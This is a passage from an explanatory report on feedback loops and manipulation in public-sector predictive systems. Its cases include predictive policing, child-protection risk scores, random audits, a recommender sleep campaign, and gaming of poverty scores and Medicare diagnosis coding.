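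About two-thirds of the target audience saw an advert, and each of the four advert groups produced more than 10,000 clicks. The click count is better read as a sign of heavy traffic than as an exact figure, because Rogers also reports an average of 5.5 views per person, which would mean that people clicked on most of the adverts they saw. Enrolment didn't rise detectably. Among people who weren't already on SNAP, the estimated effect was −0.03 percentage points, and the trial could rule out a gain of more than about 0.4 points. Even at that upper limit, each added enrolment would have cost $42, about twice the $20 in an earlier study that sent letters to older people.

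Enrolment in the control groups rose by 0.6 percentage points during the same months, although the adverts didn't target anyone in them. If Code for America had run the $1,800 campaign without a control group and seen the same rise among its audience of 11,810, it would have reported about 70 new enrolments at about $25 each, and might well have bought more adverts. These people had already typed in their income and Social Security number, and some would have come back to finish without the adverts.

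A platform's own count of conversions can mislead in the same way. It includes people who clicked on an advert and then applied, but they may have been about to apply anyway, like most of group A. Comparing two adverts doesn't solve this, because one can get more conversions than the other even if neither increases enrolment. The only way to measure the adverts' effect is to withhold them from a random part of the audience and compare enrolment between the two groups, using records that cover everyone, including those who apply on paper or at a county office.

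A control group can also reveal harm. About 13% of the people in the trial were already on SNAP, and those in the advert groups were more likely to leave the programme in the first two months. Some returned later, so the adverts may have confused them. Rogers treats this as speculative because it rests on a small part of the sample and he hadn't planned the analysis.

The result comes from one campaign, in a county where people may have grown used to such adverts. The campaign also didn't test Facebook's usual conversion targeting. Just before the launch, Facebook restricted Code for America's ability to track applications, so Rogers had to set the software to reach as many people as possible. If it had been set to maximise applications, it might have found more people whom an advert could persuade, but it might equally have found more who were about to apply anyway, because both kinds of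 application look the same in the data it learns from.

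## Learning from data that the system's own decisions produced

The position and exposure biases described earlier can become permanent when a system retrains on its own log. Suppose two equally attractive vacancies each appear 1,000 times on the invented job site, one always at the top of the page and the other always in tenth place. The first gets 50 clicks and the second gets 10, because only a fifth as many visitors look that far down. A model that ignores position will predict click rates of 5% and 1%, so it will keep the first vacancy on top. The next log will then seem to confirm the prediction. A third vacancy that was never shown has no clicks, so nothing in the log can raise its score.

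People can lose out in the same way. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how users whose tastes a model predicts poorly get less relevant recommendations and so use the service less. That leaves even fewer records for improving the model's predictions about them. In an employment service, these users might be people who have just arrived in the country or who rarely search online.

The loop can also be hard to see from any one user's list. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses about a million real Amazon purchases by 2,191 people to simulate an online shop that keeps retraining its recommender on purchases the recommender has influenced. As the loop ran, individual shoppers bought a wider range of products, but with most of the recommenders tested, purchases across the whole shop became more concentrated on a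 few popular ones. An employment service that checked only whether each jobseeker saw a varied list would miss this concentration, which does more damage when each vacancy can take only one person.

In much public-sector work, a system's decisions shape its training data through inspections instead of clicks. A benefits office finds fraud only in the claims its inspectors open, and a child-protection agency confirms neglect only in the homes it visits. These are selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only for cases selected by an earlier decision. Unopened claims may include fraud, but if a team labels them all "no fraud", its model will learn that the claims inspectors ignore are honest. If the team leaves them out, the model will learn only about the kind of claim that inspectors already suspected.

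### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to forecast where crime will happen, to help police decide where to patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed it with an urn model from probability theory. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

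Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because a former commander preferred to patrol A. Write n for the number of balls of each colour and λ for the chance that a patrol finds a crime. Then

chance that the next new record comes from A = n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

With equal rates, λ cancels and the chance is 60/100, A's current share of the record. The expected share therefore stays at 60% however long the patrols go on. In any single run, the share varies at first, then settles, usually within about 5 percentage points of 60%. A ends up with more than half of the patrols in about 98% of runs. After ten thousand new records, the force would still have roughly the same wrong estimate.

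The outcome is worse if the force sends every patrol to the district with the longer record. B then produces no new records, and if the software trains only on recent months, B's 40 old ones eventually drop out of the training data too. The table shows A's expected share of the record under these rules and under a correction that Ensign and colleagues propose.

| Rule | Start | After 100 new records | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
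|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow the record | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Every patrol goes to the leader | 60% | 80% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Patrols follow the record, with the correction | 60% | 55% | 51% | 50% |

If the rates instead differ slightly, with a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and 11% in B, and the two districts start with equal records, the next new record comes from B with probability 0.11 / 0.21, or 52.4%. As B's share of the records rises, it gets more patrols, which tend to raise its share further. At every step, the odds that a new record comes from B are 1.1 times the ratio of B's records to A's, so the split can settle only when one district has all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with them all, although it has only 10% more crime.

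The proof concerns the very long run, and the drift can be slow. Starting from 50 records each, the force would have to log about 7,000 crimes before B's expected share reached 60%, and more than a trillion before it reached 90%. Discarding old records makes the drift much faster. If a busy force discards 1% of its old records every day, B's share reaches 90% in roughly six years. Engagement teams regard frequent retraining on recent data as good practice because tastes change. Of the practices carried over from engagement prediction, it is therefore the one that makes this fault most urgent. An agency that updated its rules once a decade could have the same selective labels and see little runaway.

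### Correcting the record

The correction relies on knowing how likely each patrol was. In 1,000 patrols with equal crime rates, A gets 600 and produces 60 records, while B gets 400 and produces 40. Dividing each count by the share of patrols that went there gives

A: 60 / 0.6 = 100  B: 40 / 0.4 = 100

and the difference disappears. Survey statisticians have used this kind of weighting since the 1950s, for samples in which some people had a better chance of selection than others. Ensign and colleagues get the same result by throwing records away. The force keeps each record from A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and the reverse for B, which leaves 60 × 0.4 = 24 records from A and 40 × 0.6 = 24 from B.

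Weighting can't help a district that had no chance of a patrol, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. It also works badly when the chance is tiny. If B gets 1% of 1,000 patrols, the police will find one crime there on average, and it will count as 100. But there is a 37% chance that they find none, and then the corrected record shows no crime in B.

Crimes that residents report enter the record whether or not a patrol was there, so they weaken the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from the two Oakland, California, districts with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on public health surveys, an estimated 56.7% of the two districts' drug use took place in the busier one. When patrols were assigned using only the crimes they discovered themselves, they were eventually always sent to that district. If residents' reports get half the weight,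 the model's formula puts the busier district's share at about 60%, about three points too high. But this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. The researchers cite considerable evidence that they don't, and warn that their corrections might then fail.

They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system used by the Los Angeles police, in 300 year-long runs. Its predictions varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right level. When the researchers filtered the incidents before feeding them in, the predictions moved around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy. The simulation used a weighted coin toss to assign police to an area each day. In ordinary use, as the paper describes it, officers go to the areas with the highest predicted rates, so a force would have to change how it assigns patrols before the filter could work.

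All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. According to the paper's abstract, earlier work had "empirically" shown runaway loops, but that work, by Lum and Isaac in 2016, also simulated what PredPol would do in Oakland. Neither study followed the patrols of a police force that used the software. The studies show that the way such systems learn produces the loop, but not how far the loop has gone in any city.

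### A child-protection score that predicts the agency's own decisions

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score for reports of child neglect since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, but its call screeners can decide whether to investigate most reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the screeners a score from 1 to 20, based on more than a hundred facts from county databases, including past reports, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care.

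The label is removal, meaning the child enters foster care within two years. Nobody records neglect itself, and removal is at least a sign that several people thought the danger was serious. The label is also selective, because the county has to investigate a family before it can remove a child. The developers trained the model on children from reports the county had chosen to investigate.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, obtained the county's data and audited the tool. In *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU asks how anyone can judge the tool's accuracy when it both predicts and influences the agency's future actions, "creating a feedback loop". A high score leads to an investigation, which makes removal possible, and the removal then counts as a correct prediction.

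The ACLU also objects to how the county combines scores. If a household has children with scores of 5, 10 and 18, the county labels the whole household "high risk", even if the report concerns only the first child. Under this rule, 33% of Black households fall into the high-risk group, compared with 20% of others. The county investigates high-risk households unless a supervisor overrides the default, so the rule also affects which families will appear in future training data.

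The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none by publication. The county had already answered the main question in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). It argued that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency, because a judge decides and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. It also compared the scores with hospital records and found that 0.65% of children with a score of 20 had a hospital visit for a self-inflicted injury, against 0.03% of those with a score of 1.

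The argument about judges covers only the last decision, because a judge can refuse to remove a child but never sees the families that the agency didn't investigate. The hospital comparison is a better answer, because an injured child can turn up in an emergency department whether or not the county has opened a file. It shows that the score is informative about harm, but not that it is equally informative for families the agency watches closely and families it hardly knows.

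The ACLU's criticism combines two faults that have different remedies. The training data for the first two versions predate the tool. The second version, for example, used reports from 2010 to 2014. Those models could reproduce the habits of earlier caseworkers, but their training data couldn't reflect the effects of their own scores. The feedback loop begins when the county retrains the model on later removals, or uses those removals to measure its accuracy.

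### What happened when caseworkers saw a score

Allegheny County hired a Stanford University team to compare outcomes before and after it introduced its family screening tool. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) reports that screeners investigated more high-scoring children and fewer low-scoring ones. Removals from home within six months of an investigation fell, and the gap in removals between Black and White children may have closed entirely.

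However, the later period ran from October 2019 to March 2021, so it included the first year of the pandemic, and the county had changed other policies too. The share of investigations that led to a case for services fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, where the score plays no part in the decision to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) used such reports as a comparison group and also found smaller racial gaps in investigations and removals. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool. Both evaluations count decisions by the child-protection system, so they don't show whether the children were safer.

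A randomised trial in Colorado measured that more directly. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, studied a large county that adopted a similar score, also trained to predict removal. From November 2020 to March 2022, a random draw decided for each household whether the teams choosing which reports to investigate could see the score. The trial covered 4,681 children, whom the researchers then followed through statewide hospital records, which the model's developers hadn't used.

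Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% standard. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a drop that just met that standard. The total number of investigations didn't rise, so the teams seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate.

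The results on disparities are weaker. Gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by an estimated 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier draft on the Colorado trial reported a statistically significant reduction in hospital disparities, which the Allegheny summary repeats, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that strong result to an error in how their statistical software handled the calculation. They also found that teams with the score investigated far fewer low-scoring Black children, bringing the rate close to that for other low-scoring children. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

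The teams investigated high-scoring children about as often with the score as without it, so they weren't simply following it. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of a family's history, which left more time to discuss what had changed. A removal score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, and the teams still had to judge whether a visit would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. So a model trained on a flawed label may still be useful to people who weigh it with other information, even if following it automatically could do harm.

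The trial doesn't settle the argument about feedback, because it tested a model trained on data from 2010 to 2014 and lasted only 17 months. A newer randomised trial shows how the loop could start. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that, across 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-scoring children in foster care. The children may well have benefited, since later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no sign that racial disparities widened. But if a county trained its next removal model on the resulting records, some of the removals that seemed to confirm the score would have happened because of it.

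### Giving every case a chance of selection

A team can correct such data only if it knows how each case was selected. It should therefore start by logging each case's selection probability alongside its outcome. Many systems have no useful probability to log. For example, a tax agency that audits the 1,000 returns with the highest scores selects each return with a probability of either one or zero, and no weighting of the audited returns can recover anything about the others. The agency has to reserve some audits for returns chosen at random. This is a form of exploration, which means deliberately choosing some cases at random, or against the score, to learn about them.

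Suppose an agency receives 100,000 returns, and its model marks 2,000 of them as suspicious. The agency has the budget for 1,000 audits. It audits 900 of the suspicious returns and 100 of the other 98,000, choosing at random within each group.

| | Suspicious returns | All other returns |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Audits | 900 | 100 |
| Probability of an audit | 0.45 | About 0.001 |
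| Errors found | 450 | 5 |
| Estimated errors (errors found ÷ probability) | 1,000 | 4,900 |

After weighting, about 83% of errors are outside the suspicious group, although the raw results suggest that nearly all are inside it. The model is still useful, since an audit inside the group is ten times as likely to find an error as one outside it.

Auditing some returns at random means finding fewer errors. If all 1,000 audits had gone to suspicious returns, they would have found 500 errors instead of 455, so the random audits reduce the total by 9%. One year of random audits also gives only a rough estimate. With five errors in 100 audits, the true number of errors outside the suspicious group could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,600 to 11,000. If the pattern held for five years, the range would narrow to about 3,200 to 7,100. An agency that cancels random audits after one year because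 they "find nothing" has missed 45 errors and gained only the rough estimate.

Random audits can also test a new targeting rule, as they did in the US tax studies described earlier. Targeted audits alone couldn't have done this, because they provide too little information about the people a new rule would pick. An agency can use random audits to train and check the model, then use the model to choose its other audits.

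The agency can use a single pool instead of two, in which the probability of an audit rises with the score but is never zero. Similarly, a job site can give each suitable vacancy some chance of a place on the page, which lets the site estimate how much of a vacancy's appeal comes from its position.

Weighting and random selection correct for who was examined, but not for what the examiner recorded. If patrols in one district stop more people per hour, or caseworkers judge one group's homes more harshly, a random visit will reproduce that bias. The remaining remedy is to use an outcome that someone else records, as the Colorado researchers did with hospital visits. The agency's own data showed no significant change in repeat reports or removals, so if the researchers had used only that data, they might have concluded that the score had no effect.

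Outside records need checking too, because a fall in hospital visits could mean that frightened parents had stopped taking injured children to a doctor. Grimon and Mills found no significant fall in hospital visits overall, which makes this explanation less likely. They also left out the first 30 days after each report, because investigators sometimes send children for long-overdue treatment.

### The cost of exploring on people in need

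Reading one random vacancy in a list of ten takes a jobseeker a few seconds, but a random tax audit can put an honest family through weeks of paperwork and delay their refund, and a random child-protection visit can be traumatic. Leaving a dangerous case alone to learn from it would be worse. In Colorado, the law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score, so agencies there could not decide at random whether to investigate such a case.

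Programmes can usually leave more to chance in the cases that staff find hard to decide. If a programme has 90 places and the people ranked 80th to 100th have nearly the same score, the score gives little reason to prefer one to another. Drawing lots for the last places doesn't reduce the number of people helped, and it shows what the programme does for people near the cut-off. It doesn't show what the programme would do for people far below the cut-off, who may be the ones the model misjudges most. To learn that, the programme has to give them a few places that would otherwise go to people who seem to need them more.

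Teams can also randomise the information that staff receive rather than the service. In the Colorado trial, every report got the usual discussion, and the random draw affected only whether the team could see a score. This is easier to defend than a lottery for investigations, but it can still leave some children worse off. If about half of the children were in the comparison group and the estimated effect is right, that group had roughly 80 more injury admissions than it would have had with the score. Nobody knew this beforehand, and many people expected such scores to do harm. A comparison group becomes much harder to justify once the evidence is strong enough to act on.

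The harm from never exploring is less visible because it falls on people who don't appear in the data. Families no inspector visits and jobseekers the system never shows a suitable job have no specific decision to complain about. People chosen at random for extra help, such as a few more calls from a health worker, have little to object to. But people chosen at random for inspection bear extra suspicion for everyone else's benefit, so an agency could at least keep these inspections short and compensate people for their time.

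### A sleep campaign that raised late-night viewing

Better data makes a system better at pursuing whatever goal it already has. One example comes from one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, which tried to get people to go to bed. For a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, it asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

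The platform ranks videos by a weighted score of predicted actions, much like the feeds described earlier. For a random 10% of users, it added a fixed bonus to the score of any sleep reminder between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user received one reminder, so the campaign directly changed at most one video in a daily feed of about 400. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. In the first group, 18.5% received a reminder, and in the second, 2.3% did.

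Viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total time on the app rose by 2.18%. These averages include the large majority of users who never received a reminder. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, while the increase in total use faded after about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". Before the campaign, the recommender rarely showed some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that those users might like them. The reminders showed these users celebrities. Some kept watching, and the recommender updated its estimate of their tastes. After the campaign, it could offer them more of what they liked, and they stayed up later.

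The changes in the feed fit this account. The share of gaming videos rose by about 4% of its previous level and stayed there for the next eight weeks. The shares of anime and sport also rose, while those of books and cars fell. Across 38 categories, the ones that gained most tended to be those that people who liked celebrity videos were already seeing. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, did not increase.

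The random assignment is convincing evidence that the campaign increased late-night use, but why it did so is less certain. The researchers couldn't inspect the recommender's internal estimates. Users also became more likely to watch the videos they were offered in almost every category, which could mean better matching or a stronger attachment to the app. The theory predicts the largest change among users who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content before the campaign. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant. The estimated effect of actually receiving a reminder is also surprisingly large, implying that one short video nearly doubled a person's late-night viewing that week.

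A second experiment could separate the explanations. The platform would show reminders to everyone in the trial but exclude the resulting views from the training data for a random half. If late-night use stayed high only in the half whose views were included, the recommender's learning would be the cause. A public agency that runs a health campaign on a commercial platform could ask for the same exclusion as a condition of taking part. Otherwise, each person who responds to its message also gives the platform training data for a system that ranks videos by how long people will watch.

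## When people and agencies respond to the score

The feedback loops in police patrols and child-protection scores can arise even if nobody outside the agency knows a score exists. Once people learn that a score decides who gets money or help, they have a reason to change the data that goes into it, and so do the officials and contractors who collect that data.

Suppose a town gives food vouchers to households that score as poor. Owning a television counts against a household, and sending the children to school counts in its favour. A family can hide the television when the interviewer calls, which is misreporting. It can sell the television, which looks the same in the town's records but is a wasteful change, because the family gives up something it wants and hardly needs food more than before. Or it can send the children to school more often, which is a useful change if the town wants children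 in school.

A click predictor works as long as the link between the recorded features and clicks stays much the same after launch. That is usually a safe assumption with users, because few people bother to fake an interest in gardening videos just to be shown more of them. Welfare applicants have more reason to misreport, since someone who falsely claims to have no savings may get a year of health insurance.

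The people who study engagement companies' formulas are mostly the makers of videos, posts and websites. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) notes that companies spend many millions of dollars a year altering their websites to rank higher in search results. Engagement companies usually defend against this by keeping the formula secret and retraining the model on newer data. An agency that adopts an engagement pipeline is likely to adopt both practices, along with a model that treats applicants' answers as fixed.

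### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia's Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN, gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The score was a weighted average of answers about housing, utilities, education and the family's make-up and income. Urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but municipal staff interviewed the families and entered the answers.

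In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover examined records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in towns and cities. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people dropped abruptly just above the cut-off of 47 points, and the drop grew over the following years. Real poverty doesn't change abruptly at 47 points, so without manipulation nearly as many people should score just above the cut-off as just below it. They found no such drop in household surveys, where a low score brought no benefits.

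They then looked for families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families interviewed in the same municipality and month. They found about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and municipalities had interviewed 91% of them after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. Their records all had the same score (31), schooling, earnings, possessions and supervisor.

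The suspicious records make up only about 2% of the 18 million, but this method can't detect someone who changed a single family's answers more carefully. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) cite Camacho and Conover's estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

Most recorded scores were the correct totals for the recorded answers. Whoever cheated had changed the answers, so a computer check of the arithmetic would have found few errors. Some families hid their possessions, according to anecdotes the researchers collected, but families acting alone could not have produced 45,000 matching interviews.

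Local politicians had a motive, because people who gained health insurance might vote for the mayor's party. Before the formula was widely known, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews shortly before elections. Once it was known, officials could offer a qualifying score. The break at 47 was larger in places with closer mayoral elections, and there is weaker evidence that it was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations.

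### Televisions in Indonesia

*The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and Sumarto, 2018) reports much less distortion in a nationwide experiment in Indonesia. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards to the census it used to target anti-poverty programmes. If families changed what they owned to look poorer, they would buy fewer televisions in those provinces.

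Sales figures showed no detectable change in television purchases, and SIM card ownership didn't change either. But in a separate survey some months later, the added question reduced reported television ownership by 16%, according to Björkegren and colleagues, though this effect then faded. The "lack of distortion" in the paper's title therefore applies mainly to wasteful changes. Misreporting did occur, though apparently on a much smaller scale than the invented families in Colombia.

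The most important difference may be who did the manipulating. The Indonesian experiment tested how households respond to a question, and each household controls only its own answers. In Colombia, one official with access to the data could change thousands of records. Knowledge of the formula probably mattered too, since Colombian officials knew the weights and the cut-off, while an Indonesian family asked about televisions could only guess how much the answer counted. Giving up a television is also a large sacrifice for a small and uncertain change in a score, whereas denying that you own one takes almost no effort.

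Households can manipulate scores without officials, though. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found sizable bunching of scores at a benefit cut-off in the country of Georgia, and they study it as manipulation by households. So the Indonesian result doesn't show that families won't manipulate their scores when they know the cut-off.

### Deriving a robust rule

People can change almost any feature with some effort or expense, and a feature that is easy to change may still be informative. So instead of dropping every question that people can answer falsely, Björkegren and colleagues choose the weights by predicting how people will respond to them. A simplified case with two features shows how.

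Suppose an agency pays each applicant

payment = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the recorded features, β₁ and β₂ are their weights, and α is a fixed amount. Write z₁ for the value that the first feature would have if nothing depended on it. Moving the feature away from z₁ costs the applicant time, money or the risk of getting caught. Let this cost be ½c₁(x₁ − z₁)², so that each further step is harder than the one before.

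A small further step costs c₁(x₁ − z₁) per unit and raises the payment by β₁ per unit. The applicant stops when the two are equal:

β₁ = c₁(x₁ − z₁), which gives x₁ = z₁ + β₁/c₁

The second feature works in the same way. People therefore shift each feature in proportion to its weight and in inverse proportion to the cost of changing it. Together, the two shifts raise the payment by

M = β₁²/c₁ + β₂²/c₂

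Manipulation makes payments less accurate because some people find it easier than others. If everyone found it equally easy, every payment would rise by the same M, and the agency could subtract M from α. Payments would then be as accurate as before, although applicants would have spent effort worth half of M for nothing. Let g be a person's ability to manipulate, so that someone with g = 2 shifts each feature twice as far as someone with g = 1, and someone with g = 0 can't shift either. A person's payment then rises by g × M. The agency can subtract the average rise, but it doesn't know each person's g.

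Now suppose the right payment for each person is b₁z₁ + b₂z₂, plus a part that nobody can predict. To keep the algebra short, let z₁, z₂ and g be unrelated to each other, each with a variance of 1. Once the agency has adjusted α, its average squared error, leaving out the unpredictable part, is

(b₁ − β₁)² + (b₂ − β₂)² + M²

The squared differences are the price of using weights other than the ones that fit honest data best. M² is the error caused by uneven manipulation. The total is smallest when

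β₁ = b₁ / (1 + 2M/c₁) and β₂ = b₂ / (1 + 2M/c₂)

The easier a feature is to change, the more its weight shrinks. M depends on the weights, so a computer has to find all three numbers together.

For example, suppose the first feature is a self-reported hardship score, with b₁ = 4 and c₁ = 3, and the second is the size of the applicant's home, with b₂ = 2.25 and c₂ = 24. Half of the applicants have g = 0 and half have g = 2. An ordinary model trained on honest data uses weights of 4 and 2.25. The robust weights are 2 and 2, with M = 1.5.

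| Average squared error | If nobody manipulates | If everyone who can does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights (4 and 2.25) | 0 | 61.5 |
| Robust weights (2 and 2) | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Paying everyone the same amount would have an error of 21.1. With the ordinary weights, the agency does far worse than that once people respond, because half of the applicants each collect 11.1 more than they should. The robust rule avoids most of this damage, but it is less accurate than the ordinary rule if nobody manipulates. It is also harder on people who can't or won't manipulate, because the agency lowers α by 1.5 to offset the average gain from manipulation, and these people gain nothing.

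The robust method doesn't always reduce the weight on an easily changed feature. If the people most in need can also change the feature most easily, the change itself is a sign of need. Long queues for small benefits can work like this, because people with well-paid jobs tend not to join them. The method also doesn't account for changes that are good in themselves. If a town wants children in school, reducing the weight on attendance would remove some of the incentive to attend, so a team should first decide which features it wants people to change.

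### Testing the rule on Kenyan phones

To use the robust rule, an agency needs to know how hard it is for people to change each behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Nairobi with an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones, though not the content of their calls or messages. The app resembled those of Kenyan lenders, which use phone records to help decide who gets small loans. In some weeks the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as a few shillings for each text sent, and in other weeks it offered no reward.

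Paying people an extra US cent per text raised the number of texts by about 25 a week, while paying a cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by about half. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, since they depend on somebody else. People near the top of the ability range found it about twice as easy to manipulate their records as people near the bottom.

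In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week to people whose phone use looked like a high earner's, for example. The experiment randomized whether an ordinary or a robust rule set the payment, and whether participants saw the formula. For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.6 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.4 cents per outgoing text. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the penalty to 0.1 cents per outgoing text, because people can easily send fewer texts.

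The table gives the typical error, the gap between what the rule paid a person and what it should have paid given that person's real characteristics. It pools all the characteristics the researchers tried to predict.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

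If nobody manipulates, the robust rule raises the error by about 8 cents, or 2%. When participants could see the formula, the rule reduced the error by 51 cents, or 11%. The robust rule therefore makes sense even for a team that isn't very worried about manipulation. For income alone, both differences were smaller, and the gain when participants could see the formula was within the margin of error.

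The experiment is better evidence about manipulation than about choosing people for aid. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income in this fairly uniform group, so the errors were about as large as the payments, which averaged between $3.50 and $4. Participants faced each formula for only a week at a time. Applicants to a permanent programme would have longer to learn how to manipulate the formula, and businesses might start teaching them.

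Few agencies can run months of randomised rewards before launch. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tried a cheaper method, asking people in a survey how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. For the income rule, their model predicts that using the survey answers would deliver about four-fifths of the improvement that using data from randomised rewards would. For a rule that predicted intelligence, the survey answers brought no improvement, but there was little to gain.

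### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

Predicted medical cost led to racial bias when a hospital used it to choose patients for extra care. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses a similar prediction to set payments to the private insurers that cover about 35 million people through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each person, and pays more for people with higher predicted costs. Spending is the right label for this purpose, but the insurers submit the diagnoses that the model uses to predict it.

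Suppose the government pays an insurer $12,000 a year to cover someone with an average risk score. If one more recorded diagnosis raises the score by 10%, the insurer gets another $1,200, regardless of how the diagnosis came to be recorded or whether the person needs more care. The insurer could invent the diagnosis, which is misreporting. It could send a nurse to record an old condition that nobody then treats, which is a wasteful change if the record has no other use. Or it could find untreated diabetes and treat it, which is a useful change.

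The model's prices come from traditional Medicare data, where the government pays for each service and doctors have less reason to record every condition. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that more intensive coding made 2024 risk scores in Medicare Advantage about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. For 2026, it projects a difference of 10%. The government reduces all the insurers' scores by 5.9%, the legal minimum, which leaves them about 4% too high. The projected cost is $22 billion, out of $615 billion in payments.

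Coding accounts for only part of the extra spending on people in private Medicare plans. MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on them in 2026 than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare. About $57 billion of that comes from favourable selection: people who cost less than their scores predict are more likely to join private plans. This would continue even if every diagnosis were recorded correctly.

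The two main corrections to coding resemble the two parts of the robust rule. The 5.9% cut is like lowering α, because it removes the same share from everyone. It works badly because insurers differ so much in how intensively they code. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that lost money because they coded less intensively than the cut assumes. Eight organisations had average coding more than 20% above traditional Medicare and kept most of the gain.

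The other correction is a new version of the model, phased in from 2024 to 2026, which reduces the effect of coding differences on payment. MedPAC estimates it lowered coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years. Insurers adjusted their bids in response, and the money they receive for extra benefits still reached a record.

The size of the coding gap is in dispute. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, an industry advocacy group, cites an estimate of only 1.5 to 2% from leaders of the government agency that runs Medicare. Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* confirms that agency leaders published their own estimates in early 2026. If their figure describes the gap after the 5.9% cut, it is about half of MedPAC's. If it describes the gap before the cut, the cut more than offsets the gap, at least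 on average. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* describes the criticism of MedPAC as part of an advocacy campaign to discredit the commission. However, the lower estimate should not be dismissed just because it appeals to insurers, since it comes from officials who have the full payment data.

Even without agreement on the size of the gap, Medicare could ask what it would lose by ignoring the most doubtful diagnoses. *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas* (Andriola, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) estimated that loss for people under 65 with commercial insurance. Clinicians and health policy experts rated each group of diagnoses from 0 to 5 according to how vague it was and how easily an insurer could exploit it. The researchers also ranked related conditions by seriousness, so that recording a milder form of a disease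 adds no payment for a patient who has a serious form.

With every diagnosis included, a model explained 53.9% of the variation in spending. Dropping the diagnosis groups that raised moderate or serious concerns, about an eighth of the total, reduced the figure to 53.5%. Dropping every group that raised any concern, nearly half of the total, reduced it to 46.9%. So removing the worst codes barely affects accuracy, but a formula that nobody could exploit would be noticeably worse at paying for sick people. The study relied on experts' opinions about which codes are easy to exploit, and since no insurer has been paid under this formula, it can't show how much coding would change.

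### Job-training targets before machine learning

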